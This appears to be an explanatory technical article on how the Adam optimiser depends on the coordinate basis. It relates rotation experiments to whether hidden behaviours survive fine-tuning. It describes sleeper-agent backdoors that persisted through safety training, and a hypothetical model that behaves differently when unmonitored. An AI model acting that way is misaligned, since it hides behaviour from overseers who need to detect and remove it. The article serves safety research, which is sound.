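# Adam's dependence on the coordinate basis and the survival of hidden behaviours under fine-tuning

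## How Adam uses coordinates, and what it means for a behaviour to persist

Adam is an optimiser, a rule for turning the gradient of a loss into changes to a neural network's weights. It sets the size of each weight's step from that weight's own history of gradients, whereas plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights. Adam trains language models much faster than plain gradient descent, and it became the usual choice for training them. Because Adam sets step sizes separately, the path it takes depends on the coordinates a programmer uses to describe the network. If the programmer describes the same network and loss in rotated coordinates, gradient descent still passes through the same sequence of models, but Adam passes through a different one.

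That side effect may matter for a problem in AI safety. Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, partly to remove unwanted behaviour, but such behaviour sometimes survives. How easily a hidden behaviour survives fine-tuning with Adam might depend on whether it sits in a few weights and neurons or in a direction spread thinly over many. This is a hypothesis, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

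### The SGD and Adam updates

Write all of a network's weights as one vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries. At step $t$ the training program draws a batch of data, computes the loss $L_t$ on it, and takes the gradient $g_t = \nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1})$, whose entries give the slope of the loss along each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which owes the first word of its name to the random choice of batch, moves against the gradient:

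$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is a single number, the same for every weight.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the raw gradient with a ratio of two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t \odot g_t$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

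Here $m_t$ averages recent gradients and $v_t$ averages their squares. The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and the square root and division are also entrywise. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how slowly old gradients drop out of the averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps, and dividing by $1-\beta^t$, where $t$ is an exponent, corrects this. The small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, keeps the denominator away from zero.

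A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size moves by about $\alpha$ at each step, almost regardless of how small that gradient is, because multiplying all its gradients by a hundred makes both the top and bottom of the fraction a hundred times larger. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less, because positive and negative values cancel in $\hat m_t$ while their squares add up in $\hat v_t$. The constant $\epsilon$ matters only when gradients are extremely small. A steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ produces half the usual step, a much smaller one produces almost none, and a gradient that has always been exactly zero produces no step at all.

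Most current training uses a variant, AdamW. Practitioners commonly add a pull towards zero on every weight, and the older way of doing so was to put a penalty on large weights into the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that under Adam the pull then passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so that weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW takes the pull out of the fraction:

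$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \alpha\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this decoupled weight decay. Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction, whatever its gradients have been. The form above is from *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024); Loshchilov and Hutter leave $\alpha$ out of the last term.

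### Rotation equivariance

A rotation of the parameter space is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, so it preserves lengths and angles. Given a loss $L$, we define the rotated loss $L^{(R)}(w) = L(R^\top w)$, whose value at $R\theta$ equals the value of $L$ at $\theta$. We then run an optimiser twice with the same settings and batches, once on $L$ from $\theta_0$ and once on $L^{(R)}$ from $R\theta_0$. The optimiser is rotation-equivariant if, for every rotation $R$ and every step $t$, the second run is at $R\theta_t$ when the first is at $\theta_t$.

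SGD passes, and the proof that Maes and colleagues give comes down to two lines. The first is the chain rule and the second is the update:

$$\nabla L^{(R)}(R\theta) = R\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

$$R\theta - \alpha R\,\nabla L(\theta) = R\,\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

Momentum does not depend on the coordinate basis, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average. Neither does decoupled weight decay, because a vector can be shrunk and rotated in either order with the same result. AdamW's dependence on the basis therefore comes entirely from dividing each coordinate of the momentum by the square root of that coordinate's running average of squared gradients.

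There the trouble is the square. For a general rotation,

$$R\,(g \odot g) \neq (Rg)\odot(Rg)$$

so the gradient-size estimates from the first run do not tell us, by any rotation, what the estimates in the second run will be. A small case makes the effect visible. Take two weights and a first gradient of $(3, 4)$. On the first step $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so (ignoring $\epsilon$) Adam moves by $-\alpha(1, 1)$. Turn the axes until the same gradient reads $(5, 0)$. Adam now moves by $-\alpha$ along the first new axis and not at all along the second, which in the old coordinates is $-\alpha(0.6, 0.8)$. The first step is 41 per cent longer than the second and points 8 degrees away from it, although the model, the data and the loss are the same. SGD moves by $-\alpha(3,4)$ in both cases. With more weights the gap in length widens. A first gradient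 that lies along one axis gives a step of length $\alpha$, whereas a gradient of the same total size with equal shares on a million axes gives a step a thousand times as long.

Swapping the square for another function would not fix this in update rules that use only the current gradient and apply one fixed function to each of its entries. Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that such a rule commutes with every rotation only if the fixed function is linear.

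As an exception, reordering the coordinates or flipping the sign of any of them leaves Adam's path equivalent. Under a reordering, each square moves with its entry. Under a sign flip, the square stays the same and $\hat m_t$ changes sign, so the step does too. Singh calls the combined operations signed permutations. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, state the result for reorderings alone. Their Adam has $\epsilon$ inside the square root and no correction for the zero start, but neither difference affects the argument. An experimenter who finds that Adam treats a rotated model differently can use a signed permutation as the control, because it rearranges the stored numbers just as thoroughly but should have no effect.

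A second control replaces Adam with Scalar-Adam, which uses one number for the whole network in place of the vector $\hat v_t$. This number is built from the mean squared gradient entry $\lVert g_t\rVert^2/d$. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the number is the same in every basis and the method is rotation-equivariant. Scalar-Adam keeps Adam's momentum and its overall adjustment for gradient size, and drops only the separate adjustment for each weight. Xie and colleagues use nearly the same construction under the name AdaSGD. Another optimiser, SOAP, keeps a separate adjustment for each coordinate but runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system computed from gradient statistics.

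### Three bases

Writers on this subject use "the basis" to mean at least three different things, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

The basis of stored weights, also called the standard basis, has one axis for each number in the network's weight files, so the GPT-2 model that Maes and colleagues trained has 124 million axes. Adam does its squaring along these axes.

The neuron basis is a basis for the activations inside a layer. A hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function separately to each entry, or neuron, of the result. The common ReLU function, for instance, keeps positive entries and sets negative ones to zero. Rotating the entries before the function and undoing the rotation afterwards gives a different network, so the architecture distinguishes these axes whatever the optimiser. SGD is equivariant to rotations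 of the parameter space as a whole, but a behaviour that depends on a single neuron can still survive fine-tuning with SGD better or worse than one that depends on many, because the nonlinearity affects which neurons receive a gradient.

The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its coordinates ought to be arbitrary. If you apply any invertible linear map to the stream and fold the compensating map into every matrix that reads or writes it, the network computes the same function. In a standard transformer's forward pass, only the normalisation step, LayerNorm, depends on the basis. That dependence is slight, and a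 simpler version that rescales the whole vector by one number removes it. In such a model, a feature should lie in a more or less random direction. In their 200-million-parameter model, whose stream has 1,280 coordinates, that would put about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 per cent, of the feature's magnitude on each coordinate.

In the matrix that carries the residual stream into a hidden layer, each stored weight connects one stream coordinate to one neuron. Because Adam treats stored weights separately, it also singles out coordinates of the stream, though the architecture gives no reason to. A function-preserving rotation rotates the stream by $R$, replacing each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$ and each matrix $W$ that writes to it with $RW$. This also rotates the space of stored weights, but leaves the network's output on every input unchanged. SGD started from the original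 and from the rotated copy produces two models that agree on every input at every step, apart from rounding error, but Adam does not guarantee this.

### Backdoors and clean fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might write secure code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a vulnerability. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", which are language models with deceptive backdoors. The backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some instances, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers.

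The backdoor rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. If a model misbehaves on 950 of 1,000 triggered prompts before further training and on 600 after it, the rate has fallen from 95 to 60 per cent. The measure is coarse because it describes only outputs. The rate can be zero while the weights still hold most of the backdoor, or stay at 100 per cent even though the behaviour has weakened and is close to disappearing.

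Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour. Its loss is an average over clean inputs, so its gradient has no term for what the model does when the trigger appears. If the trigger produces the behaviour less often after this training, that is a by-product of changes the clean data caused in weights the backdoor also uses. The details of the optimiser matter because they determine how far each weight moves for a given clean gradient, including weights where that gradient is tiny or, as with neurons that are dormant on clean data, zero.

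The same reasoning applies to behaviours that nobody planted. Suppose a model tends to act differently when it has evidence that no one is monitoring it, and no example in the fine-tuning set provides such evidence. Fine-tuning then exerts no direct pressure on that tendency, just as it exerts none on a backdoor. A backdoor is easier to study because the experimenter knows the trigger and can measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after fine-tuning, but it is an imperfect substitute. Experimenters instil backdoors with many explicit examples and often a very specific trigger, so the weights may encode them differently from behaviours that arose during ordinary training. The two could then have quite different neuron alignment (the degree to which a few individual neurons carry a behaviour), which is the quantity in dispute.

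Much fine-tuning does not touch the original weights at all. In the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the trainer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. If the original model has a backdoor, the weights that encode it remain in place and fine-tuning can only override them. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original model, including the backdoor. In a LoRA fine-tune, Adam updates the entries of $A$ and $B$, not those of $W_0$, so an argument about how a behaviour lines up with the entries of $W_0$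 does not carry over without further work.

### The claim as a chain

The hypothesis about Adam and hidden behaviours consists of three links:

1. Adam's training path depends on the basis of stored weights.
2. Learned behaviours line up with that basis to some degree.
3. How closely a behaviour lines up with the basis affects whether later training erases it.

The strength of the evidence for these claims varies widely. Adam's dependence on the basis is proven, and experiments that train transformers in rotated coordinates show that it has practical effects. The evidence that learned behaviours line up with the basis is real but harder to interpret. The nonlinearity favours the use of individual neurons whatever the optimiser. The architecture favours no particular basis in the residual stream, but Elhage and colleagues found alignment there too, which they tentatively attribute to Adam.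 The hypothesis does not strictly require Adam to be the cause, because Adam would still scale the update to each stored weight separately if a behaviour lined up with those weights for some other reason.

The step from alignment to erasure is supported mostly by reasoning from the update rule and by experiments designed to answer related questions. It also does not follow from the other two steps, because Adam could take a model and its rotated copy along quite different paths and still remove the backdoor from both at the same rate. If the rates do differ, the argument as stated does not establish which would be faster. A behaviour concentrated in a few weights might survive because clean gradients never reach those weights, or it might be easier to destroy because a few full-sized Adam steps to those weights would be enough.

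## Training transformers in randomly rotated coordinates

Algebra shows that Adam follows a different path in rotated coordinates, but experiments are needed to tell whether that path is worse, because different paths can reach equally good models in the same time. Maes and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Both groups found that randomly rotating the whole parameter space makes Adam worse at training transformers. Maes and colleagues also varied which weights the rotation mixes, and Xie and colleagues looked for a property of the loss that would explain the result.

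### Rotating the gradients instead of the network

An experimenter does not have to rebuild a network to rotate its parameter space. Maes and colleagues left the weights in the standard basis and rotated only the gradients that Adam received. At each step their program computes the gradient $g_t$ as usual and multiplies it by $R$. Adam turns the rotated gradients into a step $u_t$, which the program multiplies by $R^\top$ and adds to the weights:

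$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + R^\top u_t$$

Multiplying both sides by $R$ gives $R\theta_t = R\theta_{t-1} + u_t$. Since $Rg_t$ is the gradient of the rotated loss at $R\theta_{t-1}$, the vector $R\theta_t$ takes exactly the path that Adam would take on the rotated loss.

With SGD the step is $u_t = -\alpha R g_t$, so the two rotations cancel and the run should match an unrotated one. Maes and colleagues used this to check for rounding error, and the rotations did not affect SGD. They also did the rotations in single precision and avoided FlashAttention, a fast routine for computing attention, because it increases numerical deviations.

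The size of $R$ is a bigger obstacle. Both groups trained the small GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. A full rotation matrix for those weights has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Both groups therefore built $R$ from pieces that are easy to store and apply. Maes and colleagues rotated blocks of weights separately, each with a small matrix, and used permutations to bring distant weights into the same block.

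Xie and colleagues also used a random permutation. They combined it with multiplying matrices of weights on both sides by random orthogonal matrices $U$ and $V$:

$$X \mapsto U X V^\top, \qquad x'_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} U_{ik}\, V_{jl}\, x_{kl}$$

This leaves the sum of the squared entries of $X$ unchanged, so it acts on those entries as a rotation, and every new entry depends on all the old ones. Each layer of this GPT-2 has a 768 by 3,072 matrix, which contains 2.4 million entries. An unrestricted rotation of them would require 5.6 trillion numbers, whereas $U$ and $V$ together require about 10 million. The permutation alone would have no effect on Adam, but without it the two multiplications would mix only weights within the same matrix.

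Neither construction samples evenly from all possible rotations. Maes and colleagues therefore also ran tests with rotation matrices of different sizes.

### Which weights can mix without harm

A layer's weight matrix $W$ has one row for each output neuron and one column for each input neuron. Maes and colleagues compared four scopes of rotation, which differ in how far apart two weights can be and still be mixed.

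| Scope | Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on Adam in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into the same neuron (one row of $W$) | No harm; GPT-2 slightly better |
| Input-wise | Those leaving the same neuron (one column of $W$) | Worse |
| Layer-wise | All those in one layer, with queries, keys and values as separate layers | Worse still |
| Global | All those in the network | Worst |

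They trained GPT-2 this way on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and two networks on the ImageNet-1K image collection: a vision transformer (ViT) with 22 million parameters and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Global rotation slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16 per cent and of the vision transformer by 96 per cent. If a slowdown means extra steps to reach the same loss, the vision transformer needed almost twice as many steps. For the narrower scopes they give loss curves, which follow the same order as the table.

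The large runs took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so the slight gain for GPT-2 under output-wise rotation could be due to chance. The ranking of the scopes is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears in both transformers.

An example with two neurons, each with two incoming weights, shows why the boundary between neurons matters. At the first step, the gradient is $(10, 10)$ for the first neuron and $(0.1, 0.1)$ for the second. In the standard basis, Adam moves all four weights by $\alpha$ at this step, so the second neuron learns as fast as the first despite its smaller gradient.

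Rotating each neuron's pair of weights by 45 degrees, which is an output-wise rotation, changes the gradients to $(14.1, 0)$ and $(0.14, 0)$. Adam moves by $\alpha$ along the first axis of each pair, and rotating back turns this into a step of $0.71\alpha$ on every weight. The steps are shorter, but the two neurons still move by the same amount.

An input-wise rotation by the same angle pairs each weight of the first neuron with the corresponding weight of the second. The gradient pair $(10, 0.1)$ becomes $(7.1, -7.0)$. Both gradients are now large and nearly equal in size, and Adam's step is $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. Rotated back, this step is $(-1.41\alpha, 0)$, which changes only the first neuron's weight.

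Global rotation has the same effect on a larger scale. Averaged over random rotations, the squared size of each entry of $Rg$ is $\lVert g\rVert^2/d$, whatever the sizes of the original entries, so the differences that Adam would use to set separate steps largely disappear. Consistent with this, Maes and colleagues found that the values of $v_t$ in trained GPT-2 models were much more concentrated after global rotation than in ordinary training.

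Much of Adam's benefit in transformers therefore seems to come from giving different neurons different step sizes. Giving each weight into a single neuron its own step size adds little, which Maes and colleagues take as support for newer optimisers that store fewer gradient-size estimates. This also suggests that individual weights may be too fine a unit for studying whether hidden behaviours survive fine-tuning. Adam may update a feature spread across one neuron's incoming weights in much the same way as a feature held in one of those weights, but may update a feature spread across many neurons differently.

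The function-preserving rotation of the residual stream involves two of the four scopes. It is output-wise for the matrices that read from the stream, because it mixes weights within each row, and input-wise for the matrices that write to the stream, because it mixes weights within each column. If the results carry over, most of the slowdown in a rotated model should come from the matrices that write. This is an inference, since Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients of ordinary networks and did not compare pairs of equivalent networks.

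### Convolutional networks

ResNet-50 lost very little performance under any of the rotations. Maes and colleagues suggest that Adam gains little from the standard basis in such networks, which might explain why Adam has only a small advantage there and why SGD often does better. They treat this as a conjecture that needs more evidence.

Xie and colleagues found a clearer effect in a smaller network of the same family, ResNet-18, which they trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They compared Adam with SGD and with AdaSGD, which, like Scalar-Adam, uses one gradient-size estimate for the whole network. Each optimiser had its own best learning rate from a grid of twelve. The final training losses were:

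| Optimiser | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0640 | 0.0472 | 0.0359 | 0.0735 |
| Rotated Adam | 0.0905 | 0.0574 | 0.0485 | 0.0817 |
| AdaSGD | 0.1140 | 0.0854 | 0.0787 | 0.0915 |
| SGD | 0.0777 | 0.0698 | 0.0723 | 0.1115 |

Rotation raised Adam's loss by 11 to 41 per cent. In Xie and colleagues' results, SGD reached a lower loss than rotated Adam at batch size 16 (0.0777 versus 0.0905), although they write that rotated Adam still beat SGD at every batch size.

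The two ResNet results do not necessarily conflict. All the losses in the table are close to zero, so small absolute differences look large as percentages, and Xie and colleagues kept the runs short to bring out differences in speed. The networks and datasets also differ. Still, the claim that "ResNets barely suffer" is safe only for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Better bases than the standard one

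If random rotations do harm, it is tempting to conclude that the standard basis is the best one for Adam. Maes and colleagues showed that it is not. They took the gradient matrix $G$ of each layer and computed its singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$G = U S V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure the gradient's size along each matching pair of columns of $U$ and $V$. The researchers then ran Adam on $U^\top G V$, the gradient in the basis given by those columns, and recomputed $U$ and $V$ every 250 steps. GPT-2 trained noticeably better this way than in the standard basis, with little overhead.

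This rotation combines an output-wise part with an input-wise part. A random input-wise rotation does harm, so the result must depend on which directions the rotation picks out as well as on its scope.

SOAP turns this idea into a practical optimiser. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *SOAP* as an improvement on Shampoo, an earlier method that ran AdaGrad, one of Adam's predecessors, in a regularly updated rotated basis. For each weight matrix, SOAP keeps two running averages of products of the gradient with itself:

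$$P_t = \beta P_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t G_t^\top, \qquad Q_t = \beta Q_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t^\top G_t$$

SOAP uses the eigenvectors of $P_t$ as the columns of $U$ and those of $Q_t$ as the columns of $V$, and updates both periodically. It divides the rotated gradient $U^\top G_t V$ by the root of its averaged squares, as Adam does, then converts the resulting step $N$ back to the coordinates of the stored weights as $U N V^\top$. For a single gradient $G$, the eigenvectors of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ are the singular vectors of $G$, so SOAP's basis is a time-averaged version of the one Maes and colleagues used. SOAP becomes Adam if $U$ and $V$ are fixed at the identity matrix.

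Vyas and colleagues reported that SOAP needed over 40 per cent fewer steps and over 35 per cent less time than AdamW to train language models of 360 and 660 million parameters with large batches. SOAP therefore lets an experimenter train a backdoored model in a different basis without the slowdown caused by a random rotation. However, the resulting comparison is harder to interpret than one between two random rotations, because SOAP's basis depends on the gradients and changes during training.

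### Smoothness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Researchers studying how fast an optimiser converges usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change much over a short distance. The usual definition measures both the change and the distance in the Euclidean norm, which rotation does not change. A theory based on this definition gives Adam the same guarantee before and after a rotation, so it cannot explain why rotation slows Adam down.

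Xie and colleagues replaced it with smoothness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A loss $L$ is $H$-smooth in this norm if, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert \nabla L(x) - \nabla L(y)\rVert_1 \;\le\; H\, \lVert x-y\rVert_\infty$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The $\ell_\infty$ norm suits Adam because Adam tends to move every weight by a similar amount. The Euclidean length of such a step grows with the number of weights, but its $\ell_\infty$ norm does not.

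The role of $H$ is easiest to follow in SignGD, which is Adam with both decay rates set to zero. It moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient. To first order the loss falls by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and smoothness limits how much curvature can take back:

$$L(\theta_t) \;\le\; L(\theta_{t-1}) - \eta\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta_{t-1})\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H\eta^2$$

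Adding this up over $T$ steps and choosing the best $\eta$ gives a bound on the smallest gradient along the way:

$$\min_{t}\ \lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2H\,(L(\theta_0)-\min L)}{T}}$$

According to this bound, if $H$ doubles, SignGD may need twice as many steps to reach a gradient of a given size. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for Adam without momentum. They left momentum out because it makes their bound worse, although it helps in practice.

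The constant $H$ is hard to compute for a real network, so they estimated a stand-in from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The stand-in is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries:

$$\lVert \nabla^2 L\rVert_{1,1} = \sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\right|$$

A rotation can change this sum greatly. If the Hessian is diagonal, the sum has only $d$ nonzero terms, but a rotation generally makes the other entries nonzero too. The corresponding quantity for AdaSGD is $d$ times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue, which rotations don't change.

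Xie and colleagues first tested this on a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights, where they could compute everything exactly and vary the amount of rotation. The sum per dimension rose from 0.012 without rotation to 0.08, 0.51, 1.24 and 2.60 as the rotation grew. Adam's loss after 100 steps rose with it, from 0.00002 to 0.00066, 0.00134, 0.00183 and 0.00254. AdaSGD's loss was 0.00405 in every basis. Each loss is an average over ten random seeds at the best learning rate. The steady rise in Adam's loss is good evidence that the harm grows with the amount of rotation.

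The comparison with AdaSGD fits the theory less well. AdaSGD's constant on the same scale is 1, so it should have outperformed Adam at the two largest rotations, but it never did with momentum switched on.

### GPT-2 with and without rotation

Xie and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText for 100,000 steps. They used the same peak learning rate, $6 \times 10^{-4}$, for Adam, rotated Adam and AdaSGD. Adam reduced the loss fastest, followed by AdaSGD, and rotated Adam did much worse than either. Adam also beat plain SGD, for which they had tried eleven learning rates.

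Rotated Adam might simply have needed a different learning rate, so they tried two others. At half the original rate, all three adaptive optimisers did worse. At three times the original rate, Adam improved, rotated Adam got worse, and AdaSGD failed to train. None of the three rates restored rotated Adam's performance, although three values make for a coarse search.

Rotated Adam surprisingly did worse than AdaSGD. If rotation only evened out the gradient sizes, rotated Adam should behave roughly like AdaSGD, which uses a single size estimate. The first step suggests one reason for the difference. AdaSGD's first step points exactly against the gradient, while Adam's uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. After a thorough random rotation, these entries are distributed much like random draws from a normal distribution, so the sign vector has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$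 with the gradient. Rotated Adam's first step is therefore about 37 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent, and the direction of that error depends on the arbitrary choice of rotation. This calculation covers only the first step, and averaging over later steps will change the angle.

The measured constants rank the three optimisers in the same order as their training losses. At the end of the GPT-2 runs, the estimates were 2.35 for Adam, 4.24 for AdaSGD and 14.37 for rotated Adam. In ResNet-18 at batch size 256, they were 0.0036 for Adam, 0.99 for rotated Adam and 1.54 for AdaSGD. Rotated Adam and AdaSGD switch places between the two networks, both in the constants and in training loss. This supports the theory, because a simpler account in which rotation just cancels Adam's advantage would not predict the switch.

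The constant is a poor measure of how much rotation harms training. Rotation multiplied it by about 6 in GPT-2 and by about 270 in ResNet-18, yet the loss in ResNet-18 rose by only 35 per cent. Taken literally, the bound would allow for six times as many steps in GPT-2, but Maes and colleagues measured a slowdown of 16 per cent with a model of the same size on the same text. The constants also come from separately trained models, so they reflect where each optimiser ended up as well as the basis it used.

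### Other explanations for the slowdown

Maes and colleagues used their GPT-2 runs to test three basis-dependent assumptions that theorists make about Adam. A useful assumption should look more favourable under rotations that help Adam and less favourable under rotations that hurt it. None of the three met this criterion in tests with global, output-wise and SVD rotations.

The assumption of bounded gradients, that no entry of any batch's gradient exceeds some constant, failed worst. Maes and colleagues estimated that constant as the largest entry over 1,000 batches. Global rotation made the estimate much smaller, because rotation spreads a few large entries over many coordinates. By this measure, Adam should have trained faster after a global rotation.

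The sum of absolute Hessian entries matched Adam's performance more closely. It rose under global rotation, as Xie and colleagues had found, and fell under SVD rotation, which is consistent with the faster training. It did not match the results under output-wise rotation, so it leaves out something that affects Adam's performance.

The third assumption is that the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, with large entries only between weights in the same group. At first, this seems to fit well. In one attention layer of the unrotated model, the entries linking weights of the same neuron were far larger than the rest. Output-wise and SVD rotations kept this pattern, but global rotation destroyed it.

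But theorists who rely on the assumption usually also treat the entries outside the blocks as zero. Maes and colleagues tested this by calculating how much each group of entries contributes to the change in a weight's gradient when all the network's weights change slightly. When the changes were random, weights in other layers contributed $1.48 \times 10^{-4}$ and weights of the same neuron $2.86 \times 10^{-5}$. When the changes followed Adam's actual updates, other layers contributed more than 400 times as much as the same neuron. Each entry outside the blocks is tiny, but there are so many that together they outweigh the entries inside. So the fact that output-wise rotation is harmless does not mean that each neuron trains independently of the others.

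Another quantity, the standard deviation of the singular values of a layer's update divided by their mean, tracked performance under all three rotations. A lower value means the singular values are more equal. The value was lowest under the SVD rotation, highest under global rotation, and about the same under output-wise rotation as with no rotation.

A simplified case shows why the SVD rotation has this effect. The gradient $G$ becomes the diagonal matrix $S$ in the basis of its singular vectors. Adam's first step divides each nonzero entry by its size, leaving 1, and rotating back gives $UV^\top$, whose singular values are all 1 if $G$ has full rank. Muon, another recent optimiser, is designed to produce the same kind of update by a different method. Maes and colleagues describe the link between more even singular values and faster training as a correlation, and offer no theory to explain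 it.

### From training speed to erasure

Both experiments trained models from random weights and measured how fast the loss fell on ordinary data. Neither involved a backdoor, a trigger or a fine-tuning stage, whereas the persistence of a hidden behaviour concerns what a trained model does on inputs that the fine-tuning data never include.

A rotation could change either training speed or the survival of a backdoor without changing the other. Output-wise rotation did not slow GPT-2's training, but Adam still took different steps, and two models with the same loss on ordinary text can respond differently to a trigger. A rotation that slows fine-tuning might also preserve more of a backdoor because the model has changed less. Anyone who uses rotated training to test persistence would need to compare models at equal loss on ordinary text as well as after equal numbers of steps.

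The two-neuron example suggests a direction for the effect. The neuron with the small gradient takes a full step in the standard basis but no step after the input-wise rotation. If clean data give a backdoor's neurons small but nonzero gradients, Adam would disturb those neurons more in the standard basis than in the rotated one, so a backdoor confined to a few of them might be easier to erase in the standard basis. This would not apply to neurons whose clean gradients are exactly zero, because Adam's gradient step in the standard basis leaves their weights unchanged.

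## Equivalent models that Adam trains apart

Testing whether a rotation changes what Adam learns, and not only how fast, requires two networks that compute the same function before training and a way to compare them afterwards. Singh trained such pairs in a preprint on matrix problems, small transformers and LoRA adapters. The two networks stayed equivalent under SGD and Scalar-Adam but diverged at the first step under Adam. The diverged networks usually still performed about equally well, and when Singh fine-tuned rotated copies of a pretrained GPT-2, averaging their weights did not worsen performance.

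### One function, many sets of weights

Suppose a model stores a matrix $W$ as a product of two factors, $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $k$ columns each. The loss depends only on the product. For any $k \times k$ rotation $R$,

$$(UR)(VR)^\top = U R R^\top V^\top = UV^\top$$

so rotating both factors changes the stored numbers and leaves the model's output alone. Singh calls this freedom a gauge, a word from physics. Because SGD is rotation-equivariant, it produces the same $W$ at every step from $(UR, VR)$ as from $(U, V)$.

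Adam's first step, ignoring $\epsilon$, depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. If $G$ is the gradient for $U$, the two starting points give these changes to $U$, both written in the original coordinates:

$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(GR)\,R^\top$$

These generally differ, and so does the product $UV^\top$ after one step.

Transformers contain the same symmetry. An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. For tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the score is, up to a constant,

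$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $RW_K$ leaves every attention score unchanged, because $R^\top R = I$. This rotation acts inside one head, whereas the function-preserving rotation of the residual stream acts on the vector that passes between layers. The rotation inside a head is exact only in some designs. Singh removed the query and key normalisation that some transformers use, and also the bias terms, which would otherwise have to rotate too. Rotary position encodings, common in current language models, would allow only a restricted set of rotations.

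In LoRA the two factors are $B$ and $A$, and $(BR)(R^\top A) = BA$ for any rotation $R$. The rotation mixes the adapter's $r$ internal coordinates, where $r$ is its rank, and leaves the frozen weights unchanged.

### Four kinds of twin

Singh's method is to train two copies of a network from equivalent weights, with the same optimiser and the same data in the same order. In exact arithmetic, an optimiser that respects the symmetry would keep the copies equivalent indefinitely. Computers round, though, and rotated weights round differently. Training can amplify such tiny differences until the copies are far apart, so a gap at the end does not by itself show that the optimiser depends on the basis. Singh therefore used four kinds of twin:

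- The rotated twin (Singh's "gauge twin") has the query and key weights of each head rotated by a random $R$. This is the test.
- The identity twin has no change at all. It should stay identical to the original, which checks the code.
- The noise twin has no rotation, but random perturbations of about $10^{-7}$ on its weights.
- The different-start twin has its own random starting weights and indicates how far apart two unrelated runs end up.

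The noise twin is the control. It measures how far the optimiser drives apart two copies that initially differ only by about the size of rounding error. Adam depends on the basis if its rotated twins separate much more than its noise twins do.

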